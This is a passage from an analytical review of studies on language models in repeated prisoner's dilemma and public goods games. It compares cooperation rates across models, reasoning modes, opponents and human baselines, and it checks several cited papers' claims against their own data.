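They ran these comparisons on the named prisoner's dilemma, again in self-play over 50 rounds. Their measure of distance from equilibrium runs from 0, if both copies always defect, to 2, if both always cooperate. If the two copies cooperate equally often, half the distance is their cooperation rate, shown here in parentheses:

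| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.04 ± 0.01 (2%) | 0.04 ± 0.05 (2%) | 0.43 ± 0.10 (22%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.00 ± 0.00 (100%) | 0.00 ± 0.01 (0%) | 0.93 ± 0.55 (47%) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.00 ± 0.00 (100%) | 0.44 ± 0.75 (22%) | 0.84 ± 0.94 (42%) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.00 ± 0.00 (100%) | 0.29 ± 0.29 (15%) | 1.34 ± 0.54 (67%) |

Llama 3 70B went from cooperating in every round to defecting in nearly every round when it reasoned step by step. Both Qwen models also shifted toward defection, though less consistently. For Qwen 32B, the spread between runs is larger than the average cooperation rate, which suggests that most runs ended close to full defection while a few remained cooperative.

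Private reasoning had a weaker and more variable effect on the larger models, perhaps because the prompt allowed reasoning but did not require it. Private reasoning made the smallest model more cooperative.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also claim that a model's internal state before it reasons matches how it behaves afterward, but this rests on a mistake. The final probability of cooperation inside the model was 0.39 for Llama 8B, 0.59 for Qwen 72B and 0.82 for Llama 70B. They say that cooperation after step-by-step reasoning follows the same order, but they count Llama 70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, when it means full defection on their own scale. Llama 70B therefore cooperated least after reasoning, despite leaning most toward cooperation beforehand.

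Much of the drop in cooperation may come from the prompt, which stated that both players defect in equilibrium. A model that reasons about this text can easily reach the answer it contains. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the statement only when models answered directly, and they did not combine reasoning with neutral labels. Ong did combine them and found the opposite effect, with GPT-4o cooperating more often on the first move when it reasoned in writing.

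### Reasoning in other social dilemmas

Several studies have found that models cooperate less when they reason in the public goods game, a group version of the dilemma. Each member decides how much to put into a common pool, which is multiplied and then divided equally. Members get back only part of what they themselves put in, so contributing nothing always earns a member the most in a single round, although everyone does better if all contribute than if none do.

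*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of one-round games in groups of four when it answered directly. Cooperation fell by about 60% with five or six reasoning steps and was 33% with 15 steps. Asking the model to reflect on its answer reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

This result carries over to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting also always earns more. It is much weaker evidence about the repeated game, where a player who reasons well may find that cooperating earns more.

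In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a repeated version with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the pool grew by a factor of 1.6. In every round, agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The table shows the average contribution and the share of free riders (agents that contributed five tokens or fewer).

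| Model | Average contribution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. All five contributed less than the conventional models in the table. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning itself reduces cooperation. The comparison also doesn't isolate reasoning, because the two kinds of model differ in their training and the prompt asked both kinds to justify their decisions.

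Unlike players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents in this game could not recognize one another and respond to earlier choices, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them new identifiers every round. This largely removed direct reciprocity, the main reason to cooperate in the two-player game. When all seven agents were in one group, a contributor also got back only 0.23 tokens for each token contributed. Low contributions under these conditions don't show that a reasoning model would defect against a single partner who can retaliate.

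Evidence from the repeated prisoner's dilemma itself is mixed. In *The Memory Curse*, models reasoned step by step and chose between Option A and Option B. They were told to aim for long-term reward and that the game would continue with 99% probability after each round. Gemma 3 12B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout cooperated consistently. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of rounds when given the last two rounds, but in only 20.6% when given the last 80. Across the four games in the study, removing the reasoning often reduced this kind of decline.

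The content of a model's reasoning also seems to matter. The same researchers trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all taken from a public goods game. After training, the model's cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in the four games when it could see 80 earlier rounds. Three of those games were not in the training examples. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not their final choice, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned partly to cooperate and only partly to think ahead.

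Newer models also differ widely under identical conditions. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso collected written reasoning for many of the decisions, and cooperation in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma still ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% across models.

Among the five models that Pal and colleagues tested, opening moves did not consistently depend on whether a model reasons before answering either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both do, but when told to maximize their own points, Gemini never opened with L and GPT-5 always did. Llama, which answers directly, opened as GPT-5 did, and GPT-4o opened as Gemini did. Since no model answered the neutral prompt both with and without reasoning, these results cannot separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models. Running GPT-5 on the same prompt at several levels of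 reasoning effort would measure that effect directly.

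## Played games against programs, other models and people

An elicited strategy predicts how a model will respond to any opponent, so games against real opponents can test it. The ten-round games that Pal and colleagues ran between five models are a weak test, because nearly every move was cooperative. Other researchers have paired models with opponents that defect. The table lists their setups, including those in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh and colleagues) and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo).

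| Study | Models | Opponents | Rounds | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B, two older OpenAI models | Each other, themselves, three simple programs | 10, announced | Options J and F, game not named |
| Fontana and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 | Programs that cooperate at random | 100 | No persona, but a stated goal of earning the most points in the long run |
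| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Gemini 1.5 and 2.5, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o Mini | Ten known strategies and a second model | Uncertain, up to about 20 | Not described in Pal and colleagues' review |
| Singh and colleagues | Not named | 240 known strategies, themselves, ten people | 50, or a 5% chance of ending after each round | Names the game, uses "cooperate" and "defect" |
| Affonso | 25 models from seven developers | Each other, themselves, fixed strategies | 10, announced | Random letters, game not named |
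| Gao and Raffo | Five small open models | Another model, with or without memory | 100 | Blue and Yellow, but the model is told it is a human |

### GPT-4 and a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points and mutual defection 5. A player who defected alone earned 10, and the other player got nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in every round with ALLC and with a copy of itself. Against ALLD, it cooperated once and then defected nine times. It did the same against a program that defected in round one and cooperated from then on.

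Together, these games point to GRIM. TFT would have resumed cooperating with the program that defected only once, and WSLS and Forgiver would have cooperated in every second round against ALLD. Pal and colleagues elicited GRIM from GPT-4o, a later model from the same developer, so the two methods agree well here.

Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as unforgiving, but forgiving the program that defected once would have lowered GPT-4's score. GPT-4 earned 90 points against that program, while tit-for-tat would have earned 74. The program never retaliates, so a player can keep exploiting it without penalty.

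The result also held in most of the reworded versions of the game. Mutual cooperation exceeded 10% of rounds in only two, both of which used coins.

An earlier version of the paper reports that GPT-4 returned to cooperation in round three when the researchers added one sentence telling it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. GPT-4 was therefore no longer following GRIM. TFT and Forgiver would also return to cooperation in that round, while WSLS would keep defecting because defection had just earned it 10 points.

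### Random opponents over 100 rounds

Fontana and colleagues played each game 100 times at temperature 0.7. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 all tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving and seldom retaliated as long as the opponent defected in less than 30% of rounds. (Pal and colleagues reverse this in their review, writing that the models fail to retaliate even when the opponent *cooperates* in less than 30% of rounds.) Llama 3 mostly defected unless the opponent always cooperated.

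A random opponent does not react to the other player's moves, so cooperating cannot bring more cooperation later, and defecting in every round earns the most. Llama 3 came closer to always defecting than the other two models, which makes it hard to tell whether it was unforgiving or was adjusting because cooperation brought no benefit.

The elicited strategies allow a prediction for the same setup. The table shows how often each of the five models would cooperate over 100 rounds if it followed its baseline strategy:

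| Model | Opponent always cooperates | 90% of the time | 50% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 40% | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 86% | 61% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 68% | 44% |

GPT-4o cooperates as much as Claude when its opponent always cooperates. If the opponent defects once in ten rounds, GPT-4o's cooperation rate falls to 10%, while Claude's stays at 91%.

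Llama 3's play in Fontana and colleagues' games resembles the GPT-4o row more than the row for its successor, Llama 3.3. The goal stated in the prompt could explain this, because Llama 3.3 switched to GRIM when Pal and colleagues told it to maximize its own points, and Fontana and colleagues also told Llama 3 to get the highest possible number of points. The models and temperatures also differ, so this is only a plausible explanation.

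According to Pal and colleagues' review, Llama 2 began to cooperate unconditionally with ALLD, which always defects, after round 50 when it could see the full record. No reasonable strategy calls for this, and questions that give the model only one or two rounds of history would never reveal it.

### Tournaments against known strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which language models played against ten programs, and successful strategies made up a larger share of the next tournament. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, Claude forgave and reciprocated, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents but retaliated against defectors, and the OpenAI models were relatively cooperative.

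The descriptions of Claude and Gemini fit the elicited strategies, although most of the models are different. After exploiting the other player, Claude Sonnet 4 always returned to L and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. The OpenAI result may be compatible with GPT-4o's GRIM strategy despite the apparent conflict, because GRIM cooperates in every round with any opponent that never defects first, and several of the ten programs never do.

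Singh and colleagues used a much larger field of 240 strategies and repeated each pairing with 20 random seeds. They report that the models matched or beat the best classical strategies, and that the models opened by cooperating, retaliated and sometimes forgave. This is weak evidence about play under neutral wording, because the prompt names the game and all three habits are standard advice for playing it.

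Part of the evidence for the models' success is the number of games they won, but a player can win many games by defecting and still finish with a low total score. Tit for tat (TFT) never outscores its opponent in a game, yet it won both of Axelrod's tournaments because it earned many points in games it tied or narrowly lost.

### Differences between developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* has the widest range of models. Affonso found that cooperation moved in opposite directions at two developers as new versions came out:

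| Model line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | 50.3% (GPT-4o) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1) | 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI Nano | – | 15.1% (GPT-4.1) | 1.5% (GPT-5) |
| Google Flash | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) | 56.8% (Gemini 3) |

Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated in 39.3% and 39.8% of their choices, and its four larger models in 69.0% to 71.5%. Affonso describes these figures as rates for the prisoner's dilemma in one place and for cooperation games in another, so they may combine several games.

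Affonso describes a 33-fold fall in cooperation by OpenAI's models, but this figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of its choices, close to GPT-4o Mini's rate. Cooperation still fell sharply within the Mini line, so a result for one model shouldn't be extended to its successor or to a cheaper model with a similar name.

The newest models also differ in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of opening rounds and in more than 54% through round nine, then in none of its tenth rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not defect at the end of the games that Pal and colleagues ran, so this behavior may have changed between generations. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, down from nearly 100% in the first. That decline may be a response to opponents that defect by design, since a model that answers defection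 with defection will cooperate less in later rounds whether or not it knows when the game ends.

### Why some models look nice and others unforgiving

GPT-4 never defected first against the three programs or itself, but it never forgave a defection. Its cooperation rate was 100% with ALLC, which always cooperates, and 10% with the program that defected once. A researcher would call GPT-4 either nicer than people or harsh, depending on which of these rates they reported.

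The opponents therefore account for much of the disagreement. Models tend to look nice when they play each other, but they retaliate against random programs and ALLD. The choice of measure also contributes, because an overall cooperation rate mixes the model's own tendencies with the opponent's behavior. The chance of cooperating after a defection is easier to compare between studies, although it still depends on earlier rounds.

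Wording and model generation matter too, but these studies cannot separate their effects. The older models that Fontana and colleagues found forgiving had a stated goal and played at temperature 0.7, while GPT-4 had neutral labels and played at temperature 0. No one has tested all the models in one of these setups. Affonso comes closest, and found that models still differed greatly under the same wording.

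### The computed tournaments

Pal and colleagues also calculated tournaments between the five elicited strategies for 15 experiments, both with and without each strategy playing itself.

According to the main text, Claude had 12 wins with self-play included and 11 without it, and always finished in the top three. The supplement's tables do not support this. The results below that exclude self-play come from subtracting each strategy's score against itself.

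| Experiment | Winner | Claude's rank | Winner without self-play | Claude's rank without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT-5 | 2 | GPT-5 | 2 |
| "Play like a pro" | Claude | 1 | Claude | 1 |
| w = 0.01 | Claude and GPT-5 | 1 | Claude and GPT-5 | 1 |
| w = 0.1 | Claude | 1 | Claude | 1 |
| w = 0.2 | Llama | 3 | Gemini | 4 |
| w = 0.5 | Gemini | 5 | Gemini | 5 |
| x = 1, 2 and 5 | Claude | 1 | Claude | 1 |
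| x = 3 | All tied | 1 | All tied | 1 |
| x = 4 | GPT-4o | 3 | GPT-4o | 3 |
| x = 6 | GPT-4o | 4 | Gemini | 5 |
| x = 7 | GPT-4o | 4 | Gemini | 4 |
| x = 8 | Gemini | 3 | Gemini | 3 |
| x = 9 | Gemini | 5 | Gemini | 5 |

With self-play, Claude came first in seven tournaments, including two ties, and finished outside the top three in four. Without self-play, it again came first in seven, but Gemini had more outright wins, six to Claude's five.

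Claude also does poorly on total points, ranking fourth of five in the supplement's totals for all eleven payoff experiments. Without x = 0 and x = 10, which are not prisoner's dilemmas, Claude falls to last place with 432.8 points, 0.2 behind GPT-5. Gemini has 444.9.

The result at x = 9 is easy to check by hand. Mutual cooperation earns 10 points there, mutual defection earns 9, and a player who defects alone earns 19. Gemini opened with R in 90% of calls and never returned to L after playing R. Against an opponent like that, Claude's Forgiver alternates between cooperating for 0 points and retaliating for 9. At a stopping probability of 0.01, this averages

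0.01 × 0.99 × 9/(1 − 0.99²) = 4.48 points a round.

In the other 10% of games, both players open with L and earn 10 points in every round. Claude's expected payoff against Gemini is therefore 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4.48 = 5.03, while Gemini's is 13.62. Claude's figure matches the supplement. The supplement's table is right, so the mistake is in the main text.

The baseline tournament was close. A strategy that cooperated with all five opponents in every round would score 15. GPT-5 scored 14.9793, Claude 14.9792, Llama 14.9675, GPT-4o 14.8476 and Gemini 14.5512. GPT-5 led Claude by about a hundredth of a point over a game of 100 rounds.

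Every model except Gemini opens with L and repeats it after mutual cooperation, so those four always cooperate with one another, and only their games against Gemini can give them different scores. Claude's and GPT-5's strategies differ only in what they do after exploiting the other player. Against Gemini, they reach that situation only if Gemini exploits them and then returns to L. Gemini returned to L in one of 50 calls, and if it had chosen R in that call as well, Claude and GPT-5 would have tied exactly.

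Even a clear ranking would apply only to this field of five. If ALLD joined the baseline tournament, GPT-4o would move from fourth place to first, with 15.84 points against 15.48 each for Claude and GPT-5. GPT-4o would earn 0.99 points a round against ALLD, because GRIM loses only the first round, while Claude and GPT-5 would earn about 0.50. The tournaments show that Forgiver does well among mostly cooperative strategies, but they can't show that it is a good strategy in general. At high values of x, it loses heavily to a player who opens with defection.

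### How people play

The best-known laboratory evidence on repeated games of uncertain length comes from the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette. As Fontana and colleagues summarize it, people cooperate more when the game is likely to continue. When it is likely to end soon and defecting pays much more than mutual cooperation, 70% to 90% of the strategies people use are closest to always defecting (ALLD). When the game is likely to last longer and there is less to gain from defecting, people forgive more, and tit for tat (TFT) makes up a larger share of their strategies.

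People mostly use simple strategies. The common ones are always defect (ALLD), tit for tat (TFT) and grim trigger (GRIM). Fontana and colleagues drew up a short list of strategies from earlier experiments, and it covers more than 75% of the players in those experiments. The players had real money at stake, and many began by defecting.

For games of known length, Affonso cites experiments in which cooperation declines over time, usually to between 10% and 20% in the last round. Average cooperation in one-shot games is about 37%.

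The table compares these results with those for the five models that Pal and colleagues tested. The first row uses the experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, which varied only the name of the game.

| | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | About one third or two thirds, depending on the name | 96% of calls, from 82% for Gemini to 100% for the rest |
| Cooperation in a one-shot game | About 37% | 0% for Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5, 16% for Gemini, 100% for Llama |
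| Cooperation in a known last round | 10% to 20% | 0% for GPT-5, 100% for the rest |
| When the game is more likely to end | Less cooperation | Less from Gemini and GPT-5, no change from Claude |
| Common strategies | ALLD, TFT, GRIM | GRIM, Forgiver, and mixtures close to WSLS or GTFT |

The models differ most clearly from people at the start of a repeated game, where the models almost always cooperate and many people do not. None of the models played "always defect" (ALLD) under the neutral prompt, although it is one of the most common human strategies. In the one-shot game, most of the models cooperate less than people do, so the five models are not consistently more cooperative than people. All of them except Llama distinguish more sharply than people do between a game that continues and one that does not, although this does not hold in the last round.

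An average over people also means something different from an average over calls to a model, because fifty calls at temperature 0 are more like asking one person the same question fifty times than asking fifty people once. In this sense, five models are closer to five participants than to five groups. If half of a group always cooperates and the other half always defects, the group's average cooperation rate is 50%, even though no one in it cooperates half the time.

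### Partners who change every round

Gao and Raffo also compared models with people from an earlier experiment. People who kept the same partner for 100 rounds cooperated in 56.1% of their choices, compared with 28.5% for those whose partners changed, as expected under direct reciprocity.

The open models did not show this pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated every time in both conditions. Gemma 7B cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both conditions. Phi Mini MoE and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more when the partner supposedly changed, with Phi rising from 28% to 50%.

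But the changing partners existed only in the prompt. The model played against an agent without memory, which cooperated far more than the strangers people played against. The difference can be calculated from the scores, because with this experiment's payoffs (3, 0, 4 and 1) a player gets 3 points for each round in which the partner cooperates and 1 point for each round in which the player defects. Gemma scored 270 points and defected about 12 times, so its partner cooperated in about (270 − 12)/3 = 86 rounds. The same calculation gives 100 rounds for Qwen's partner and 66 for Phi's, but only 28.5 for the average person's partners.

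People have good reason to stop cooperating when the strangers they meet usually exploit them, but Qwen never had that experience. The high cooperation rates show that telling these models about changing partners was not enough to make them cautious, but the models might cooperate less with partners who behaved as people did. The prompt also complicates the comparison because it gives the models a human role that includes a limited ability to compute optimal strategies. A fairer comparison would replay the human partners' recorded moves to each model under a neutral prompt.

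### People playing against models

Games between people and models don't require matching two separate experiments. Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4 and paid them one cent per point. One group played the ordinary model, and the other played a version that had to predict the person's move before choosing its own. Mutual cooperation was slightly more common with the predicting version, but people's average scores in the prisoner's dilemma were about the same against both. Across this game and a coordination game, people were more likely to believe the predicting version was human.

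Singh and colleagues had only ten participants, and their text contradicts their table. They write in the introduction that models adapted more slowly than people after an opponent changed its strategy, but in the table models needed 3.7 rounds and people needed 5.4. They conclude that people cooperated more after the change, but the table gives cooperation rates of 62.3% for people and 66.8% for models. With so few participants, neither difference would be reliable even if the text and the table agreed.
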